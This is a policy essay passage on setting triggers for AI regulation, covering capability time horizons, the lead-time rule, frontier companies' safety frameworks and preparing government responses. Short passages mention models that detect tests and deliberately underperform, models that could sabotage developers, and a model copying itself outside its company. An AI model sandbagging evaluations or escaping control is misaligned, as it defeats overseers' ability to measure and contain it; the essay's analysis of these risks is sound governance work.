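The table shows the two ways a trigger can be wrong. It follows *Assessing the Capacity of Adaptive Policy Pathways to Adapt on Time* (Raso, Kwakkel and Timmermans, 2019).

| | Response needed | Response not needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger reached** | Timely response | False alarm: needless response |
| **Trigger not reached** | Miss: late response or none | Correctly no response |

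Lowering the trigger value reduces misses but causes more false alarms, and raising it does the opposite. Reducing both requires a better signpost, such as one that uses more data or a more relevant measurement.

Raso and colleagues used the Afsluitdijk, the IJsselmeer dam, as an illustration. The government would raise the dam if the yearly risk of failure reached 1 in 5,000, which could happen because the sea rose faster or because storm surges grew stronger. The ten-year average rate of sea-level rise was an excellent signpost for the first cause but barely reflected the second. The highest water level each year, averaged over twenty years, reflected both. With that signpost, a trigger between about 2.3 and 2.6 metres gave the lowest combined cost of false alarms and misses.

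The same signpost was much worse at showing that the dam had become safer than expected, in which case the government could remove part of it and restore natural habitat. No trigger value kept both error rates low. Adding data from four neighbouring measuring stations helped considerably, but some risk of error remained.

Planners can also use this method to choose between an adaptive plan and a fixed action. Setting the trigger so low that it always starts the response is equivalent to taking a fixed robust action now. Waiting for the signal is worthwhile if a higher trigger would greatly reduce needless spending without causing many misses. Raso and colleagues suggest that a fixed action may be preferable if every trigger leaves a high risk of either needless spending or a miss.

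Their combined cost adds the two errors without weighting them by how likely the response is to be needed, but the best trigger depends on that probability. If a danger is very unlikely, most alarms will be false even when the signpost is good. Planners under deep uncertainty have no agreed probability to use, but they could calculate the best trigger for several probabilities and see how much it changes.

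Planners can also use more than one trigger. Haasnoot and colleagues suggest calling a signal strong if a trend like it would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, moderate at 5–15%, and weak at up to 25%. A weak signal can justify research or preparation, since little is lost if the alarm is false. Expensive construction would normally wait for a strong signal, unless it takes so long that waiting is too dangerous.

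### The lead-time rule

For AI, the trigger depends above all on how much capabilities will grow during the response. Suppose a capability doubles every D months and the response takes L months, including the time to detect the change and decide what to do. During the response the capability doubles L/D times, so it grows by a factor of 2^(L/D). To finish before the capability reaches a dangerous level, the government must start at or below this value:

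trigger = danger level ÷ 2^(L/D)

METR's time horizon is a convenient measure here. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put its doubling time at about 3.6 months in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. At that rate, the horizon would double 3.3 times during a twelve-month response, growing by a factor of about 10. If the danger level were a horizon of 160 hours, or roughly a month of full-time work, the trigger would have to be near 16 hours. The 160 hours is only an illustration, because nobody has established the horizon at which a model could let an ordinary criminal group shut down a hospital.

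Kinniment and colleagues report that public models already have horizons of up to 27 hours. At that rate of growth, horizons would reach 160 hours in about nine months, so a government that began a twelve-month response in November 2026 would finish about three months late, when the horizon would be around 270 hours.

A six-month response needs a trigger of about 50 hours, so the same government could start about three months later. The table shows how the trigger changes with both numbers in the rule when the danger level is held at 160 hours.

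| Length of response | Trigger if horizons double every 3.6 months | Trigger if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 90 hours | 119 hours |
| 6 months | 50 hours | 88 hours |
| 12 months | 16 hours | 49 hours |
| 24 months | 1.6 hours | 15 hours |

The last row applies to a law that takes two years to pass and come into force. At the faster rate, the trigger would be 1.6 hours, which the best models passed in 2025. Few governments would have started restricting AI because it could do an hour and a half of programming.

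Detection can take up much of the lead time. The 27-hour figure applies to public models. If a company used a stronger model internally for four months before release, outsiders would learn about it four months late. The formula would then have to allow sixteen months for a twelve-month response, which would lower the trigger from 16 hours to about 7. Requiring companies to report test results before they use a model internally would remove much of that delay.

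### When growth is faster or less steady than expected

The rule assumes planners know the doubling time, which can change. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on LessWrong, found that growth in time horizons had risen from about threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold. A government that had assumed a seven-month doubling time would have set its trigger for a twelve-month response at 49 hours. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, that trigger would leave only about six months to respond. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November figure still amounts to about tenfold a year.

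The measurements are also uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less reliable, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

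An error that large equals about four months of growth at the current rate. A twelve-month response that starts at a reading of 16 hours would finish four months before it is needed if the test overstates the horizon by a factor of 2.3, and four months late if the test understates it by the same factor. A government that wanted to avoid finishing late could lower its trigger to 7 hours, but if the test overstated the horizon, the response would then be ready almost nine months early. Whether that is acceptable depends on the response. Checking hospital backups nine months too soon does little harm, but halting the training of new models for that long would be very expensive.

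A sudden jump uses up warning time in the same way. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the longest measured horizon rose from about 5 hours with Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Steady growth at the current rate would have taken it to about 8 hours. The new horizon was therefore about 1.5 times the expected one, and the jump used up roughly two months of warning. To allow for another such jump, planners should divide the trigger by 1.5, lowering it from 16 hours to about 11.

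A tenfold jump would use up the full twelve months. One release could be just below the trigger and the next at the danger level, so monitoring the horizon would give no useful warning. Haasnoot and colleagues likewise expect abrupt changes to be less likely to give a signal. Lowering the trigger further eventually means acting at once, so a government that thinks such a jump is plausible has to make its response quicker to carry out or start it now.

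A jump in the reading may also be partly a measurement error, and the forum post does not take the 12-hour figure literally. Officials will be tempted to wait for a second test, but the horizon can grow by nearly half if that takes two months. The plan should therefore account for the time that any required confirmation takes.

### Comparing signposts for AI

Training compute, the amount of computation used to build a model, gives the earliest warning because a developer has to arrange for the chips before the model exists. Inspectors can also check data centres and their records. But developers keep learning to get the same capability from less computation, so compute is better suited to deciding which models to test than to showing that a model is dangerous.

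Time horizons are closer to the danger, and because they are measured in hours, planners can project them forward. But they mostly cover work that a computer can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI models designed new evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A government worried about AI systems taking over AI research would need to track the judgement such tasks require, as well as coding.

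Naam (2026) makes a broader objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, comparing company data on real work with horizons extrapolated from METR's results and other benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found inside the company and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's rate, so a trigger based on the extrapolation could start a response far too early. This is a serious problem if the danger depends on messy research work. It is less serious for cyberattacks, because an attacker can easily check whether an attack has worked and try many times, and so may not need a model that succeeds even half the time.

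Most other benchmarks give a percentage of correct answers, which is harder to project. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that scores can usually show which of two models is better but not by how much, so a small rise in the score might reflect a large gain in ability or almost none. Such a benchmark can still have a trigger if experts know roughly which score corresponds to a danger, but the lead-time rule will not work on it. AI companies often avoid the problem by naming a "tripwire capability" in their policies instead of a score.

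Incidents, such as attacks carried out with AI, are the AI equivalent of flood peaks. They get attention and can persuade people to act, but serious ones are rare and come late. The count will also rise without any change in the threat if hospitals report a larger share of attacks or investigators get better at recognising AI's involvement. A government should investigate every serious incident, but a year with few incidents is weak evidence that its plan is working.

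Employment data come later still, after companies have adopted AI and changed their hiring, and interest rates or a recession can also change the figures. They are therefore almost useless as a warning of cyberattacks. In a plan to protect workers, however, they are a performance signpost, and a government could use them to trigger wage support or retraining if it can deliver these quickly.

A plan usually needs several signposts, but Raso and colleagues warn that signposts which depend on each other can give an illusory sense of confirmation. AI benchmarks carry this risk. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, but those measures were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers had focused their training and computers can check the answers. Together they are weaker evidence of a general acceleration than they appear. The three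 signposts that the licensing government needed for the British scenarios (test results, downloadable models and attacks) are a more useful combination because each could change without the others.

Some of the best evidence is not public. Anthropic gave METR unusual access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because, it said, the information could help other developers move faster. This may be a good reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but it does not explain why a government should do without it. A government that wants to use such evidence as a signpost needs the legal power to see it in confidence.

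### Indicators that run out

A benchmark with a fixed set of problems stops being informative once models can solve nearly all of them. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, left plenty of room to measure progress when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, because the best models solved only about 5% of the problems. Once a model solves 97% of such a set, even a model that is far better at mathematics can score at most three percentage points higher.

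A plan that relies on one test can therefore lose its signpost before the response is ready, especially if the response needs a new law. Officials need to choose a replacement while the old test still works, and run both tests on the same models so that they can convert the old trigger value to the new test's scale.

Replacements are becoming more expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two specialists attempting each of fifty new 32-hour tasks would need at least 3,200 hours in total, which could easily cost more than a million dollars. The same exercise would take 1,600 hours with 16-hour tasks, the trigger level, and 16,000 hours with 160-hour tasks, the illustrative danger level. A government with a limited budget could therefore measure models much more thoroughly at the trigger than at the danger level.

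Even a good new test may give the wrong reading, because a model that can tell it is being tested might perform below its ability or behave more safely than it would in ordinary use. Evaluators can reduce this risk by keeping tasks secret, varying them and comparing the results with records of real use. They should also treat success as stronger evidence than failure. If a model completes a 16-hour task whose solution it has not seen, it clearly has that ability, but a failure may only mean that the evaluators did not get its best performance.

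## How if-then rules for AI are written

AI companies have written most of their triggers as if-then commitments. A company promises to have specified safeguards in place if one of its models has a specified dangerous capability, and to delay the model if the safeguards aren't ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. He thought such commitments could appeal to people who expect dangerous capabilities soon, because they would expect important safeguards to follow before long. He thought they could also appeal to people who doubt those capabilities will ever arrive, because they would expect the commitments to require little more than testing.

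If-then commitments suit deep uncertainty because they don't require people to agree on a forecast. People still have to agree on which capability is dangerous, how to tell that a model has it, and how much to give up in response.

### Capability, test, safeguard and pause

The primer's main example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have this expertise, and very few of them would misuse it, but a widely available model could give anyone access to it.

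The tripwire capability is the ability to advise someone with a college education, but no relevant expertise, so well that the person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky suggests that "substantial" could mean more than 10%. With a threshold of 1%, the company would have to act on much weaker models. Without a number, two evaluators could disagree about whether the same results showed that the model had the capability.

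Nobody can test this capability directly, since that would mean asking people to make and release a weapon. Evaluators can instead give volunteers safe tasks of similar difficulty and compare those who have the model with those who don't. Such studies are slow and expensive, so evaluators mostly use easier tests, such as questions about chemistry and biology. A model that does badly on the questions is unlikely to be a good adviser, but one that does well may still be unable to guide a novice through a long project, which is harder than answering questions. The easier tests can therefore reassure a company only while its models do badly on them.

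The commitment then requires the company to reliably prevent determined users from getting the dangerous advice, and to make it very unlikely that terrorists could steal the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The company needs both safeguards because anyone with the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Karnofsky specifies these results but not the techniques for achieving them. For example, a separate team could test the first safeguard by trying to get around it, and certify it only if they failed.

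If the company cannot provide these safeguards, it must not release or even store the model. A company can hardly train a model without storing it, so in practice it would have to pause development when tests showed that the tripwire was near.

The pause affects how much warning the company needs. The lead-time rule assumes that capabilities keep growing while a government prepares its response. A company that pauses stops its own model from becoming more capable, so it can start its safeguards late without making that model more dangerous. But the pause doesn't stop anyone else's models from improving. If the safeguards take nine months and a careless rival is six months behind, the same capability will be available without safeguards three months before the first company is ready.

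For early, voluntary commitments, Karnofsky proposes an escape clause that lets a company stop complying if someone outside the scheme is close to building a more capable model. The clause makes it easier for a company to sign, but the pause may then end just when several developers are approaching the tripwire together, so a government cannot count on it for extra time.

### Six proposed tripwires

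Karnofsky (2024) proposed six capabilities for such commitments in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. The table gives a simplified version of the standard of comparison for each.

| Tripwire capability | Compared with |
|---|---|
| Advising a non-expert on producing and releasing a chemical or biological weapon | A human expert adviser |
| Helping moderately funded state programmes to develop far more damaging chemical or biological weapons | A well-funded team of top experts in 2023 |
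| Making professional persuasion far more effective for the same money | Existing methods, such as advertising |
| Raising a moderately funded state's cyber operations to the highest level | The top intelligence services |
| Greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new software flaws | The existing rate of discovery |
| Automating AI research or greatly speeding it up | Human researchers at similar cost, or the pace of progress in 2022–2024 |

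A capability made the list only if it was part of a plausible threat and might arrive fairly soon. It also had to threaten very large damage, which Karnofsky defined as a non-trivial likelihood of more than $100 billion or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion. The description had to be specific enough for evaluators to design a demanding test from it.

The remaining criterion is that the safeguards should be difficult. If quick and cheap measures would make a risk small, Karnofsky would adopt them as soon as the risk seemed even somewhat plausible, which makes them fixed robust actions. He reserves tripwires for safeguards that are expensive or need long preparation. He also leaves out AI-assisted fraud, because banks could strengthen their defences after the first incidents, before the damage became too great. In the Carnegie Endowment primer, he accepts that if-then commitments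 are a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents.

Persuasion is the least developed item on the list. If a model became far more persuasive than professional campaigners, the developer might have to restrict it. But restrictions could favour people willing to break the rules, so Karnofsky thinks the better response might be to let everyone use the model for persuasion. Crossing this tripwire would start a closer review of the model's capabilities. In an adaptive plan, that review counts as a reassessment, and the developer would still have to decide how to respond afterwards.

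Karnofsky also proposes a "limit eval" for the tripwires, which is the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. For cyber operations, experts like those a moderately funded state employs would use the model to attempt very difficult attacks on organisations that had agreed to take part. A model might pass and still lack the tripwire capability, since controlled tests differ from real attacks. But the developer would have no practical way left to show this, so it should assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability.

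At least one of the six is already here. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's Astra model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

### The rules at three companies

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. It has four thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, AI systems that could commit serious sabotage, and automated research. For each, Anthropic sets out what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and what it thinks every leading developer should do. It doesn't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't.

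OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has a High threshold, for capabilities that significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and a Critical threshold, for capabilities that pose an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

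Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in September 2025, uses "critical capability levels" and requires an argument for a model's safety before general release.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What triggers a response** | A judgement that a model has crossed a threshold | A judgement, informed by tests, that a model is at the High or Critical level | Evidence that a model has reached a critical capability level |
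| **Who decides** | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | Internal governance bodies |
| **What follows** | Planned protections and a published case that the benefits justify the risks | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development as well, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them | Security measures, and approval of the safety argument before general release |
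| **How rivals' conduct matters** | It determines when Anthropic has a duty to delay | OpenAI may lower safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them | Adoption may depend on whether other developers adopt similar measures |

### Deciding that a threshold has been reached

None of these companies uses test scores alone to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI runs automated tests and chooses in advance which scores suggest that a model has reached one. Its safety group then weighs all the evidence and may order a deeper investigation. Anthropic used to rely on tests specified in advance, but in October 2024 it began to require a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold. It argued that fixed tests could miss new risks or lead to too much caution, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

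This is a reasonable way to deal with benchmarks that become too easy for models within months. The disadvantage is that an outsider has much more trouble showing that a company weighed its evidence badly than checking whether a score is above 80%.

How a rule handles unclear evidence also matters. OpenAI began stricter controls on Astra in August 2026 because it could not rule out the Critical level, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026). It reached a firm conclusion only later. Anthropic faced a similar difficulty in February, when it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that confidently ruling out the threshold was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage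 risks anyway, as it had promised to do for its most capable models.

Acting when a capability cannot be ruled out gives the company more time and removes the advantage of running weak tests. But as Karnofsky points out, it will probably never be possible to rule out a tripwire capability completely. Taken literally, the standard would apply to almost any strong model. A clear rule would state how much evidence is enough to rule out a capability, for instance that the model fails a particular limit eval after experienced evaluators have had a month to get the best performance out of it.

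OpenAI and Anthropic set different thresholds for much the same danger, automated AI research. For OpenAI, one sign of the Critical level is that a new generation of models takes a fifth as long to develop as it did in 2024, for several months in a row. Anthropic's threshold includes progress at twice both the expected rate and the fastest rate sustained without much help from AI, if AI is a plausible cause. If AI tripled the pace of research, that could cross Anthropic's threshold without meeting OpenAI's measure.

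OpenAI calls its measure of how fast AI is progressing a lagging indicator. If AI progressed at five times the 2024 pace for three months, it would make fifteen months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace before anyone could confirm that the trigger had been met. OpenAI therefore also uses a leading indicator, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", though evaluators would first have to agree on what that term means.

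Anthropic has also had to rewrite its threshold. In July 2026 it clarified that the threshold is not met if AI dramatically speeds up progress compared with what would otherwise have happened, but the overall rate stays constant or falls. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the rate of progress, but AI's contribution doubles it again. The overall rate is unchanged, so the threshold is not met, and Anthropic reasons that the old trend might simply continue. But once the shortage ended, progress could double quickly, and Anthropic would have had warning only if it had been tracking AI's contribution separately. The definition covers expected as well as observed doublings, which helps if Anthropic's forecasters notice in time.

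### What the companies then have to do

When OpenAI wrote the framework in April 2025, it had not yet specified the safeguards for the Critical level, and it promised to halt further development until it had. This is a sensible default, since a company that hasn't prepared has to stop. But OpenAI also writes the standard that ends the halt, and no outside body has to approve it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after Astra approached the Critical level.

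Even where OpenAI describes safeguards, it requires only that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on LessWrong, objects that the sections on safeguards do not state a level of assurance, and that the framework is therefore not much of a commitment. The objection is strong because OpenAI describes severe harm fairly precisely but doesn't say what probability of it would be too high. Two honest reviewers could therefore agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether OpenAI may release it. Dutch water planners, by contrast, had a target of one shortage in ten years, so they could calculate how long a policy would last.

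Anthropic has moved in the same direction. Its earlier policies listed the controls required at each safety level, an approach it now considers "overly rigid" for future models. It now asks for a strong argument about the remaining risk instead, and acknowledges that companies may have very different ideas of what counts as strong. The list was easier to enforce, but might have required the wrong protections by the time they were needed. Anthropic would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. Until somebody gives them that authority, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors, must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies are already creating.

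### When rivals change the duty

The first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Under the present version, Anthropic must delay in two situations, both involving models that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

In one, Anthropic is clearly ahead and must delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the other, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic must then match or exceed those competitors' protections, and delay until it does.

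This leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but it has not committed to doing so. It reasons that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. That is a good argument when a rival will offer the model's capabilities to everyone within weeks, because withholding the model would prevent little harm. It is less convincing when the model might sabotage its own developer, because a rival's carelessness doesn't make that sabotage less harmful and may leave the world less able to cope with it.

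OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that overall risk will not meaningfully increase, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer.

The difference between the two policies matters most when a company knows little about its competitors. This is probably the usual case, because competitors keep their best models and security arrangements secret. When evidence is lacking, the safeguards stay as they are under OpenAI's clause, while neither duty to delay applies under Anthropic's. Anthropic expects that it will often lack that evidence. A regulator who wanted to allow for competition would do better to start from OpenAI's wording.

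### Triggers inside companies and coordination between them

Even a well-written commitment covers only one company's response. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds that the companies use adaptive triggers effectively internally, with named decision-makers and required documents. The policies are much weaker when a problem crosses the boundaries between organisations or between types of risk. For example, a cyberattack might disable a biology laboratory's safety systems, or a model might copy itself outside the company but fail to improve itself, leaving people unsure how dangerous it was. The frameworks have no explicit triggers for such cases, and the people who would have to respond together might first discuss them during the emergency.

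Mengesha describes the companies' own promises as including firm commitments to halt. This description fits Anthropic's earlier policies better than the version it adopted in February 2026. The change strengthens the argument about coordination, because Anthropic's duties now depend partly on what it knows about other developers.

The proposed remedy is a public registry of responses. A public authority would publish scenarios. AI developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan giving the threshold for acting, the action and the resources set aside for it. The authority could then look for gaps and conflicts. In the case of the escaped model, it might find that the developer was relying on cloud providers to shut down the copies, while the cloud providers were waiting for the developer to identify them.

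To discourage empty promises, participants could post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their own trigger was reached. The bond would give them a reason to act, but also to choose a trigger they expect never to reach, so the registry would need someone with the power to reject triggers. Mengesha argues that companies resist precise triggers because ambiguity preserves their bargaining power with regulators and competitors. If so, a voluntary registry would probably attract vague plans, though even these could show which participants expected others to act, and whom they expected to do so.

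### Triggers in public policy

According to GovAI, companies' frameworks have served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. Laws can also make a company address risks it had dropped from its own framework. OpenAI removed persuasion from its main framework in 2025, but its separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, has a section on harmful manipulation. A law that holds a company to its own framework makes its commitments enforceable, though the company still chooses most of the thresholds.

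In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on governments to set strict requirements that start automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones and relax if progress slows. A legislature could pass such rules without predicting when they would apply.

The relaxation needs careful wording, because slower progress doesn't make an existing model safer. Safeguards for a dangerous model should depend on what that model can do. Rules that exist because progress is fast, such as how often companies must run tests, are better suited to relaxation. If time horizons doubled every 7 months instead of every 3.6, a company could test every six months instead of every three and see about the same growth between tests.

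Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) combined two kinds of trigger in their proposed Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to be audited, along with its developer's security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. Computing power is a suitable signpost for the first step, which only has to identify models that deserve attention. The treaty would also bring rival companies in the member countries under one rule, so none would need an escape clause. But the institutes would have to agree on what is unacceptable while governments and investors waited, and developers outside the treaty countries could continue development.

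Triggers can also start help for workers. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed safety nets that would expand when measures of job displacement passed set thresholds. OpenAI did not specify in the proposal who would set the thresholds, a choice that would decide much of the policy. A finance ministry worried about cost might count only workers who lost their jobs directly to AI, which is hard to prove, while a labour ministry might count every fall in hiring in occupations that use AI. The government would also need separate values for starting and ending the support. If wage support began and ended at 6% unemployment, for example, random changes in the monthly figures could switch it on and off repeatedly. Ending it at 5% would mostly prevent this.

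*Preparing for AI's economic impact*, a policy paper Anthropic published in October 2025, sorts possible measures by scenario. It suggests training grants for nearly all scenarios, assistance for displaced workers if disruption is moderate, and more radical steps, such as national funds that own stakes in AI, if change is very fast. The list usefully separates fixed robust actions from conditional ones. To turn it into an adaptive plan, a government would still need to choose statistics that distinguish moderate disruption from fast change, and decide which values of those statistics would trigger action.

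The European Union considered another kind of trigger, based on whether companies had what they needed to comply. Its AI Act places special duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards that explain how to comply were late. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed starting the duties six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, or twelve months after for AI built into regulated products. Even without that confirmation, the duties would start by December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. The Council and the European Parliament dropped the condition and made those two dates the fixed starting dates.

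Companies gained a date they could plan for, but the legislators gave up the chance of an earlier start, since the trigger could only have brought the duties forward from the final dates. The legislators also avoided the risk that people from the affected industries, who help write the standards, might postpone their own obligations by working slowly. The Commission's proposal had limited that risk by setting final dates, and any trigger that depends on somebody being ready should have a final date too.

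### Automatic and discretionary triggers

A rule can leave room for judgement when officials decide whether the trigger value has been reached and whether to respond. OpenAI's framework allows judgement in both decisions, because the safety group interprets the evidence and company leaders can reject its advice. With a fully automatic trigger, the new duty would begin when a published measurement reached a set value, without anyone's judgement in either decision.

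An automatic trigger is faster, which matters because time horizons that double every 3.6 months grow by 78% during three months of deliberation. But it does not shorten the rest of the response, since evaluators still need time to test the model and companies need time to put the safeguards in place.

An automatic trigger also repeats every mistake in the test it depends on. If the test overstates a model's abilities, the duty starts too early, and if a developer has trained its model on similar questions, officials may have no power to disregard the result. Officials with discretion can correct such mistakes, but they also make their own. In the Dutch simulation games, even professionals preparing the national water plan tended to wait for a flood before acting. Officials who must approve an expensive AI restriction may hesitate too, especially if they expect criticism for a false alarm.

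How people try to influence the outcome depends on the type of trigger. If the trigger is a published number, developers have a reason to stay just below it, for example by splitting a capability between two models that users can combine. A model might also deliberately underperform. OpenAI's framework allows for this by using a cautious upper estimate of what the model could do, but an automatic law would need the same allowance in its text. If the trigger is discretionary, developers can try to persuade the minister instead of changing their models. This gives large companies with good lobbyists an advantage, and the public may never learn why the minister didn't act.

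Automatic rules provide better accountability than discretionary ones in one important respect. Legislators must defend the threshold when they set it, before they know which company it will affect, and anyone can later see whether the duty began. A discretionary rule makes a named official responsible for the decision, but this helps only if the official must decide by a certain date and explain the result, because otherwise the official can fail to act without making a decision.

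These considerations favour automatic triggers for cheap and reversible steps, such as extra tests, reports to the government or tighter security around a model's weights, because a false alarm would do little harm. For expensive steps, such as halting the training of new models, a bad test could do serious damage, so people should be able to intervene, though the response need not wait for them to start it. For example, a licensing law could bring dormant powers into effect thirty days after two independent tests reach the trigger value, unless the minister cancels them and publishes the reasons. The minister could still correct a faulty reading, but delay alone would no longer prevent licensing from starting.

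## Preparing the response before it is needed

A dormant licensing law that takes effect thirty days after a trigger gives the minister a month to correct a false alarm. After that, the regulator has to start deciding on licences. If it has no staff who can test a model and no right to see the developer's own test results, it can only approve every application or hold them all up, and the law would protect nobody even though the trigger had worked.

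In June 2026 the US government had a power it could use quickly, but that power wasn't designed for AI models. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 model on government orders three days after launching it to the public (Arab News, *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order*, 2026). The order covered all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, and also applied to Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off both models for every customer (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

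The government could act within days because it used export controls, which already existed. But the order sorted users by nationality, and an American criminal could misuse a model just as easily as a foreign one. The government had not published the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out, so other developers could not tell what might lead to another.

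### What has to be ready

A response needs legal authority, expert staff, access to information, technical means and a rehearsed procedure. Winter and Bullock (2026) estimate in *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), that building this capacity takes years. They do not estimate each part separately, and some parts take much less time than others.

Legal authority is slow to obtain and hard to schedule. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. The main AI safety bill now before it, the FRONTIER Act, came from two House members, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. LawAI describes months of intense negotiation between them, and Trahan wrote that the April 2026 announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model and its hacking abilities had motivated her to support the bill. They circulated a draft in June and introduced the bill in July, and it was still before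 Congress in October. In September, Semafor described a still unpublished Senate bill as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027.

Governments are short of expert staff because AI companies can pay orders of magnitude more. Winter and Bullock suggest a "reserve corps" of private-sector experts whom the government could call in during an emergency. This could save a lot of time, provided officials had already arranged the contracts and security clearances.

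Access to information could be much quicker. According to Winter and Bullock, a rule the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to email the government once every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, state laws and bills mostly require developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. Officials can learn from these what a company intends to do, but little about a model still in training. In Europe, developers must report serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* notes that the most authoritative interpretation of that duty comes from guidelines and a code of practice, neither of which binds companies or courts.

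The technical means include secure places to test models, ways to shut them down, and protection for their weights. These need to be in place before anyone steals or publishes the weights, because a government cannot recall them afterward.

A procedure costs less to prepare than any other part of a response, but it is also the easiest part to neglect. According to *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), the government might have only days or weeks to respond in an emergency. Without a procedure, agencies could use up much of that time working out which of them is in charge.

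These parts also depend on each other. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised an OpenAI governance blueprint for this reason, saying that its list of obligations is really a sequence "with unstated prerequisites". Suppose a law takes twelve months, hiring another twelve, and a secure testing facility six. A government that does these one after another needs thirty months, but one that can hire and build under existing powers while the legislature debates needs only twelve. If capabilities double every 3.6 months, the lead-time rule would require the slower government to set its trigger at less than 1/300 of the danger level, rather than about a tenth, so in practice it would have to start now.

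### The four premises of radical optionality

Winter and Bullock recommend that governments avoid overregulation in the short term while quickly building the ability to regulate well, an approach they call radical optionality.

The first premise is that "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, is a real possibility within ten years. Winter and Bullock do not defend this premise, but they only need transformative AI to be possible enough to be worth preparing for, even if it is not likely.

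Their second premise is deep uncertainty about what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, and how best to manage them. This uncertainty counts against writing detailed rules today. Winter and Bullock give the example of a 1992 American law on home audio recording, which personal computers made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. One law is weak evidence about regulation in general, but it illustrates how a rule tied to one kind of device can fail.

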